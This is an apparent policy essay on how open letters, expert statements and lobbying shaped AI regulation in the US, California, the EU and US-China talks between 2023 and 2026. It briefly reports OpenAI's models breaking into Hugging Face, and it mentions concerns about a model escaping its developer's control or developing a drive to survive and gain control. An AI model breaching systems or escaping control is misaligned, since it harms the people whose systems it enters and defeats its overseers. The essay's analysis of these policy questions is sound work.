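The nearest thing to a government endorsement of the statement came eleven months later. On 21 September 2026, Aguirre notes, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, though this does not amount to a prohibition. On the same day, a UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" and cited the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. That breach is a much more likely reason for the declaration than a statement nearly a year old.

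### Five proposals in two weeks

In July 2026, company leaders and their employees published rival texts while the US government was deciding how to review new AI models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* lists five of these texts.

| Date | Who | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A standards body to test models before release, with industry funding and federal oversight |
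| 24 July | 235 companies | Support for open-weight models |
| 27 July | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Mandatory safety tests, and tighter controls on technology that helps China build powerful models |
| 28 July | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Wide access to "personal superintelligence" |
| 28 July | Employees of frontier AI companies | International tools for pacing AI development |

The two joint texts had the least detailed requests. Hassabis, writing alone, could explain who would pay for his standards body and how its voluntary reviews might later become binding. Amodei could ask for controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) without first getting chip sellers to agree.

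Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia who had rallied companies behind the open-weights letter, feared that a few companies and governments would control AI, while Amodei and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* feared that it would spread or improve faster than anyone could contain it. OpenAI supported both joint texts, since neither required it to choose between these concerns.

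Axios also reports that Altman had discussed tools for pacing AI with the White House and wanted government to control them. He told reporters the day after publication that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape *Pacing the Frontier*. If the White House had then funded such tools, outsiders could not easily have known whether the 1,200 signatures or the private conversations had mattered more. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic had already become the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause.

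Two other events that month could have changed policy without any of these texts. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which gave officials a reason to want more control over AI companies. The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed about as well as the best American ones, gave officials a reason to fear slowing down. It also showed that the US government could not restrict every powerful model by restricting American companies. Because these reasons conflicted, a lack of new rules would not show that the texts had no influence.

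Trump raised the possibility of further controls on AI development at the end of July. Semafor linked his remarks to both the OpenAI breach and *Pacing the Frontier*. The breach came first and was more alarming, so the remarks are weak evidence that the employees persuaded him.

### What the government had already begun

Two of the main US policies of that autumn were under way before the employees published their statement on 28 July.

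| Policy | Start | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue with China | Agreed in mid-May | Discussed at summits in September and November |
| Voluntary review of new models | Trump's order of 2 June | Finished by 3 August |
| Channel for AI incidents with China | US proposal of 20 September | Agreed within a week |
| Accord with AI companies | Signed on 29 September | Deadlines set on 3 December |

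The petition *Pacing the Frontier* cannot have caused the US and China to agree to talks on AI, because Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to them ten weeks earlier, during Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* explains that the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks for two years. A week before the petition, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the first talks would take place in September, with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leading the American side.

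An AI model may have helped prompt the US-China discussions in Beijing. In April, Anthropic had revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the discussions came as companies rushed to repair such flaws. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. This goal was much narrower than what the employees later requested.

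### The secret review framework

Trump's executive order of 2 June gave federal agencies until 1 August to create a classified test for identifying models with advanced hacking abilities. By the same date, they had to set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to such models before release. As 高 explains, the order also stated that it should not be read as authorising compulsory licences.

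Officials were negotiating the details with AI companies by 2 July, according to Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. Hassabis joined this discussion twelve days later, when he proposed his standards body. The framework was nearly final by 29 July, according to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, so the late-July texts had very little time to affect it.

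CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished, but the official would not describe its contents. The next day, officials met representatives of more than ten companies. People familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

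Of the five July texts, the open-weights letter matches this decision best. It appeared eleven days before the meeting, and its signatories opposed early limits on open-weight models. But no official is known to have cited the letter as the reason. The order concerned the most capable models, and Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models still lagged behind the best American ones. Reviewing open models would also have been awkward, since the United States could not make Chinese developers take part. The companies were also defending an existing freedom, which lobbying research suggests is easier than winning a new rule.

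The reviews may also be less voluntary than they sound. In June the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and made OpenAI limit the release of another. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by 高, called the result a system of "soft compliance", because a company could hardly refuse once the White House considered its model a security risk. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask how it assessed models and demand clear public rules. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

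This secrecy makes influence harder to trace. Researchers can compare a published rule with the letters that preceded it, as they did for California's resolution on the Asilomar principles, but not a framework that only officials and a few companies have seen.

### The September call to slow down

On 12 September Amodei went further than the July petition and said the industry should slow AI development to give safety measures time to catch up. Altman and Musk publicly agreed. The three run competing companies and made their case separately. Amodei proposed "embedded evaluators", independent inspectors with access to a company's unreleased models, records and internal messages.

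Trump rejected the idea the next day while visiting Ireland. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that some regulation might be necessary. His answer was much less friendly than his remarks in July, possibly because the employees had asked for tools that might never be used, whereas Amodei wanted companies to slow down. Trump was also about to host Xi and may not have wanted to seem willing to give up the American lead.

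Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer attributes the reaction partly to Beijing's fear that the United States wants to hold back China's economy, and thinks the reaction could change if Chinese companies see similar dangers in their own models. Leicht adds that US companies would first have to agree on what a slower pace means and how to check that everyone keeps to it. They might also need the government's help, because competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to limit their work.

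The call affected the agenda more than Trump's opinion. Within a day or so of Amodei's announcement, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials would meet that week to discuss next steps, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said he wanted industry leaders in "one big meeting". The meeting took place on 29 September. Johnson had other reasons to act, since voters of both parties were complaining about data centres before the November elections.

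### Letters from Congress and talks with China

Members of Congress also wrote letters before Xi's visit. On 18 September, 29 House Democrats asked the administration to discuss AI safety with China. They wrote that researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI had warned the world "last week" of a future that could endanger humanity, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). The letter documents a link between expert warnings and lawmakers' actions, but those warnings came in September, so it is not evidence that the July petition influenced them.

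Seventeen senators sent Trump a similar letter on 23 September, but on different grounds. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they cited recent "safety incidents" and press reports that he already planned to discuss AI with Xi. They were supporting talks that the administration had agreed to four months earlier.

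Two days after the House Democrats' letter requested, among other things, a permanent channel for the two countries to report AI emergencies, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The letter probably didn't prompt the proposal, since a treasury secretary would normally take more than two days to prepare one. Chinese scholars had also been suggesting the idea since May. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, for example, had called for ways to communicate about AI incidents and warned that one side might mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack.

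The petition's language did spread during these weeks. On 10 September the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report whose title clearly borrows from the petition. On 22 September Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI at the United Nations. He may have taken "pacing" from the petition, from Amodei's September essay, or from the many people using it by then.

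*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the leaders' meeting in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. But both governments confirmed that they would set up the channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither step limits how fast anyone develops AI. Earlier that week, Trump had told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern the technology.

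In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods could eventually help governments verify a slowdown, so exchanging them comes closer to the petition's request than the original talks about non-state actors did. The OpenAI breach, which had exposed the weakness of companies' own testing, would be enough to explain the change.

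After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement extends a 2024 understanding about human control of nuclear weapons. *Pacing the Frontier* did not mention military AI.

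### A voluntary accord

At the White House meeting on 29 September, Trump reached an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised to set up internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a committee of their boards review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

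Of the July proposals, Hassabis's plan is the most similar to the accord, because both start with voluntary outside checks that could later become compulsory. But Hassabis wanted one body to test everyone's models, while the accord lets each company hire its own auditor. Amodei got neither mandatory tests nor a slowdown, and said at the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

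Amodei's call on 12 September seems to have contributed more directly to this accord than any joint statement did, because Hassett and Johnson promised meetings immediately afterwards. The sequence doesn't prove this, however. Three of the company leaders who signed on 29 September had not publicly joined his call, and an accord without binding rules let them reassure the public while committing to little.

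The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form safety monitoring teams, hire auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold their first board reviews by then. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

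## AI laws contested by many separate organisations

Disputes over a specific legal text are easier to study than the effects of general warnings, because groups object to particular clauses and anyone can see whether lawmakers then change them.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. State legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). Supporters of the ban argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold American companies back in their competition with China.

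Senate rules keep provisions unrelated to the budget out of this kind of bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal money. States would have to stop enforcing AI laws if they wanted certain subsidies for broadband and AI infrastructure.

Opponents sent Congress a series of letters.

| Date in 2025 | Who wrote | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | National Conference of State Legislatures | States need flexibility because AI keeps changing |
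| 16 May | 40 attorneys general | The ban would wreck reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms |
| 19 May | Over 140 civil society groups | Companies would escape responsibility even for harm they could foresee |
| 3 June | 260 state legislators from all 50 states | States could not protect consumers and artists or respond to new problems |
| 24 June | National Conference of State Legislatures again | Same objection, now addressed to the Senate |
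| 26 June | Bodies representing states, cities and counties | Congress should not stop state and local governments making AI policy |
| 27 June | 17 Republican governors | The ban would undo state protections without a proper public debate |
| 27 June | Over 100 groups, mostly concerned with children's safety | The exceptions would save few laws, and states could lose broadband money |

These were joint statements too, but each came from a different part of American politics. The governors called the budget bill "a win for the American people" and objected only to "one small portion" of it (Republican Governors (2025)). In the letter reprinted in NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), the civil society groups wrote that other provisions also worried them and that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about some. Greenpeace and the governor of Alabama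 could hardly have signed one letter about the whole bill, but both could ask Congress to remove the same clause. Republican senators could also see from the governors' example that they could oppose the clause without looking disloyal to Trump.

The letters were less independent than the table suggests. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, organised the May letter from civil society, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. At least eleven of that letter's signatories also signed the letter on children's safety. Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), assembled the state legislators' letter and also campaigned under its own name.

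Few of the signatories were AI researchers. One legislator, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had spent five years at Google and called a decade "a lifetime in technology" (Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*). Most of the others could tell Congress about the laws they had passed or enforced, or about the people those laws protected.

### The clause that broke the deal

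Some of the most effective objections concerned details. Cruz's version included $500 million in new money, but groups warned that states regulating AI could also lose their shares of an existing $42 billion broadband programme. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that the warning brought more scrutiny from the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on what a budget bill may contain.

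Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the loudest Republican opponent of the ban in the Senate, and her vote could have decided whether it was removed. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, and four Republican senators had opposed the ban from the start, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Removing it would take all the Democrats and four Republicans, because three would only produce a tie, and an amendment fails on a tie.

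On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted several kinds of law, including those on child safety and those on copying artists' voices, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. But a law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

Opponents attacked this condition the next day. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects thirteen of their statements. A coalition of over 130 organisations explained that many of the laws respond to problems AI created, so they burden AI systems by design. A rule that chatbots must not flirt with children, for example, burdens chatbots and little else, and a company could argue in court that the exemption did not cover the rule. ARI thought even the ELVIS Act could fall under the ban. Other groups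 described what their own members would lose. A dockworkers' union worried about automation in ports, and a road safety group wanted to keep state rules on self-driving cars.

Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it early on 1 July.

This is much better evidence of influence than anything that followed the AI risk statements, because Blackburn changed her position within about a day of specific objections. She said that there were "problems with the language". *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces her statement that the people who most needed protection did not accept the language. Cruz agreed about the cause, although he had reason to blame somebody else for his defeat. He said that the deal could have "passed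 easily" but that "outside interests" had opposed it.

Blackburn had disliked the ban for weeks, however, so the groups did not have to convert an opponent. She was also under pressure at home. Tennessee's governor had signed the governors' letter, and its attorney general had appeared with her and Cantwell at an online discussion on 18 June, according to Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. In August she announced she was running for governor. A week after the vote, Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, cited the attorneys general and governors as well as the ELVIS Act and laws in other states.

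Mike Davis, a conservative activist, urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators, and said he had also privately texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral (Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025)). David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, supported the opposing side.

The 99–1 result overstates how much senators agreed. Once the ban was sure to lose, its supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, opposed the whole budget bill (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

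### Agreement about one clause did not last

The opponents had never agreed on what should replace the ban. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said there was "room for a debate" about overriding a targeted set of state laws once federal rules existed (MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*). Blackburn wanted Congress to pass children's safety and privacy laws that would override state ones. Many state legislators wanted to keep their own powers.

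These differences mattered when new proposals to block state AI laws appeared. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress against another proposed ban, according to NAAG (2025). Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. ARI organised another letter from state legislators, with 203 signatories from 42 states. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reports that 51 of them had also signed in 2025. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, but it would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and the federal government the power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate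 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The later drafts were harder to oppose jointly because they offered something in return. A group concerned mainly with catastrophic risks might accept weaker state laws in exchange for a federal power to stop a dangerous model, but a musicians' union would gain little from that. Separate organisations therefore had to keep returning to Congress, and some had to decide what they would accept.

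### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

Experts disagreed over SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it in 2024. Yann LeCun, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng and Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Li argued that it would hurt universities and open-source developers, partly because it could hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

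Companies wrote separately to ask for specific changes. In August 2024, after comments from Anthropic and others, lawmakers dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress remained opposed. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, even though a small model used in a risky setting could be just as dangerous.

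Newsom could have cited eminent scientists for either decision, much as governments could choose between rival assessments of the ozone layer in the early 1980s.

Newsom then asked Li and two other scholars, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead an expert group advising the state. Li was a prominent critic of the bill, but the group's report had to cover the evidence on AI policy more generally. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and finished the report in June. It did not endorse a particular bill, but recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check the companies' claims, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports.

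In July Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, which had until then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty of large developers | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
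| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Anthropic's position | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Endorsed |
| Expert advice | Rival letters and articles | Report that the governor had commissioned |

The report clearly influenced the contents of SB 53, since Wiener cited it when he added matching provisions. It is less clear whether the report secured Newsom's signature. SB 53 required much less of companies than SB 1047, and the largest developers opposed it less strongly, though business groups still objected. Newsom might have signed SB 53 without any report, or vetoed SB 1047 again even if the experts had recommended it. In July, the Senate had also removed the moratorium that would have discouraged California from enforcing the new law.

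In 2024 Newsom had to choose between scientists who supported a bill and scientists who opposed it. A year later he had a report with a single set of recommendations from a group he had appointed, which made it politically easier to accept a bill based on them. But the experts had recommended outside checks on companies, and lawmakers removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, so the final law was weaker than the expert advice on at least one important point.

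### The delay to the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, both sides relied on joint letters. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They said the rules were unclear and companies needed more time. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause the next day. Within a week, civil society groups wrote to the Commission urging it to keep to its timetable. The rules for general-purpose models took effect as planned on 2 August.

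But on 19 November the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. A few days earlier, more than 100 civil society groups and unions had written to oppose the wider package of changes to digital laws. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates. The rules for most high-risk uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their 2025 starting date.

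The company heads therefore got about two thirds of the delay they wanted for most high-risk uses, and none for general-purpose models. Their letter may have helped, but long delays in writing the technical standards also gave the Commission a reason to change its mind, since companies would have had to comply before they knew exactly how. Some European governments had also asked for more time. The opposing letters may have kept the delay shorter, but the Commission could equally have set its dates by when it expected the standards to be ready.

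The industry letter was also imprecise, because it requested the same two-year delay for rules that lacked standards and rules that companies could already follow. The eventual timetable treated the two groups of rules separately.

### Private calls about an executive order

On 21 May 2026 Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI while company executives were travelling to the ceremony. Under the order, companies could have voluntarily given national security agencies up to 90 days to test their most advanced models before release. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the text, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support.

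Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the decision to a last-minute campaign by Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who all called the president. Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice, slow releases, and make it easy for a future president to require tests. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

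Trump sided with the callers. That same week, more than 60 of his supporters, including Bannon, had signed an open letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which favours regulation, found that 79% of Republican voters wanted such tests.

The order Trump eventually signed on 2 June is further evidence that the calls mattered. It cut the testing period from 90 days to 30 and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licences. Both changes closely match Sacks's complaints. But some of the text might have changed without the calls, because agencies had also been arguing about who should run the tests, and the White House chief of staff had already publicly rebuked a colleague for suggesting a licensing system.

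Sacks had lost the fight over state laws in 2025, when dozens of senators had votes and many organisations could contact them. An executive order needs only one person's signature, so a phone call to that person can be enough. The callers also did not have to answer critics. Kahn notes that Musk and Zuckerberg were both developing advanced models that the tests could have delayed, and nobody outside the calls could compare the reasons they gave with their interests.

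That August, Sacks argued publicly against regulation and accused Dario Amodei of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei wrote in reply that many of the rules his company supported exempted smaller businesses or applied only to the most advanced models. Readers could check this claim against the proposals. Sacks then wrote that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and would leave models waiting for approval (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

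### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could have suspended a model, and the bill would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

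Critics responded separately over the next few days and found different faults. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that evaluators would not need a licence and predicted that they would compete to offer AI companies the cheapest and least demanding checks. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July, and argued that Anthropic's version could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was (Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Under the draft, officials would probably have had to persuade a judge before they could force a company to withdraw a model, as they had forced Anthropic to do in June.

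Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Encode had helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, a short request for pacing tools that Anthropic endorsed, but the two organisations disagreed strongly about the bill.

Anthropic told lawmakers that its draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the draft put some of its existing policy ideas, but not others, into legal language for a few congressional offices. Zvi Mowshowitz did not accept this explanation, arguing that lawmakers would naturally treat a circulated bill as what the company was asking for, so a weak draft could lower their expectations (Mowshowitz (2026),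 in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

On 7 December Amodei conceded more, writing that the company should not have presented the document as a complete bill and that the clause on state laws was too broad, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reports. He promised that Anthropic would support mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself. He also wanted safety rules that could delay or stop a release, and federal law that mainly set a minimum for the states.

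The criticism clearly influenced what Anthropic said in public. It began with the leak, and within four days the company made its first concession, on a clause that critics had attacked. But rewriting that clause would not fix the problems with evaluators or with blocking a model, and Anthropic's promise to support stronger measures has not yet changed a bill. Amodei also rejected the charge that Anthropic had abandoned strict regulation, and defended its past willingness to settle for what could pass. He said this approach had drawn criticism from both opponents of regulation and safety advocates. Sacks thought Anthropic's proposals would hobble the industry, while Hashim thought its draft would protect too few people.

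## When a joint statement overstates agreement

An official who took *Pacing the Frontier* as a sign that Encode and Anthropic wanted similar laws would have been wrong, given their later quarrel over Anthropic's draft bill. This is a mild case of false consensus, in which experts appear to agree more widely or deeply than they do.

False consensus can arise in four ways:

- Signatories read an ambiguous text differently.
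- They sign for reasons other than its content, such as getting publicity for the subject.
- They are unrepresentative of their field.
- They have doubts but keep quiet, because disagreeing in public could harm them.

Interviews can reveal that signatories read a statement differently or signed it for different reasons. A survey can show whether the signatories are typical, and an anonymous one may also reveal doubts that people hide from their colleagues.

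### Why experts signed the pause letter

In spring 2023, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. *Why They're Worried* (2023), their paper for a university course, reports that 37 people contributed and that the students interviewed 21. Almost none of them had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe.

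Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who signed the letter, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement from technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University, who also signed, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the famous signatories to give the letter public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

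Some signatories of a letter asking OpenAI to stop for six months wanted to alert regulators, or to give companies an excuse to be cautious. The signatories' views on policy were sometimes incompatible. James Koppel, a software specialist, thought nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too high. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, signed the letter even though he did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

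All the signatories who responded thought AI was developing too fast, and none wanted to leave it entirely to the market. A letter making only those two points would have represented them much better, though it might have attracted less of the attention many of them wanted.

Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted took part, and signatories with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. The letter had also attracted heavy criticism by then, which gave signatories a reason to distance themselves from it. But some signatories had expressed reservations immediately. Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, wrote that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged within days that not all signatories agreed with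 the letter "a hundred percent".

### People who never signed

Vice reported that pranksters had added false signatures to the pause letter, including those of Sam Altman, Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun. Altman's was especially misleading because it implied that he wanted his own company to stop training its next model.

The Institute had trouble keeping false names off the list. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* quotes its vice-president, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that staff had removed fake signatures from Altman and Bill Gates and tightened their checks. Altman's name then reappeared, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's. The Institute stopped displaying new names while it caught up, and said it had directly verified those near the top. By then, some people working in AI had told Gorrell that they didn't trust any of the list, although Elon Musk and Yoshua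 Bengio really had signed.

A letter's references can also mislead readers into thinking that the researchers it cites support it. Four AI experts expressed concern that the pause letter cited their work, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023). The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of the first paper the letter cites, complained that she and her colleagues had written about existing language models and the concentration of power, and had never argued that AI was becoming too powerful.

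### What surveys of AI researchers found

Surveys give a better picture of the field than lists of signatories, although people also choose whether to answer surveys. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. Most questions went to only some of them.

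| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI is more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones | 68% |
| Extinction or a similar disaster is at least 10% likely | 38–51%, depending on the question |
| Society should give AI safety research a higher priority | 70% |
| Slower AI progress would make them most optimistic | 35% |
| Faster AI progress would make them most optimistic | 39% |

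The extinction statement fits these results fairly well, since a large majority wanted more work on safety, but the pause letter fits them badly, since only 5% preferred "much slower" progress. However, the question was about the next five years, and someone could want a short pause without wanting five years of much slower progress.

Answers to the survey also depended heavily on wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Signatories of a letter about "human-level AI" may therefore have very different futures in mind. The dates are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has improved so much since 2023.

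Some researchers thought the survey was biased towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that AI Impacts received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

Another survey is good evidence that extinction is not most AI researchers' main concern, but it does not show that they dismiss the risk. In 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3.4% of 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. A researcher who thinks extinction is 10% likely may still worry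 more about misinformation, because it is already happening.

### Why the experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, to find the beliefs behind these differences. The experts tended to fall into two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool that people could switch off if it misbehaved. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop its own drive to survive and gain control. The table shows average agreement with three statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

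| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic AI risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Overall, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least one in five must therefore have agreed with both. Most of these experts could sign a statement that catastrophic risks should be taken seriously, but readers could not tell from it how many of them also thought the risks were generally overstated.

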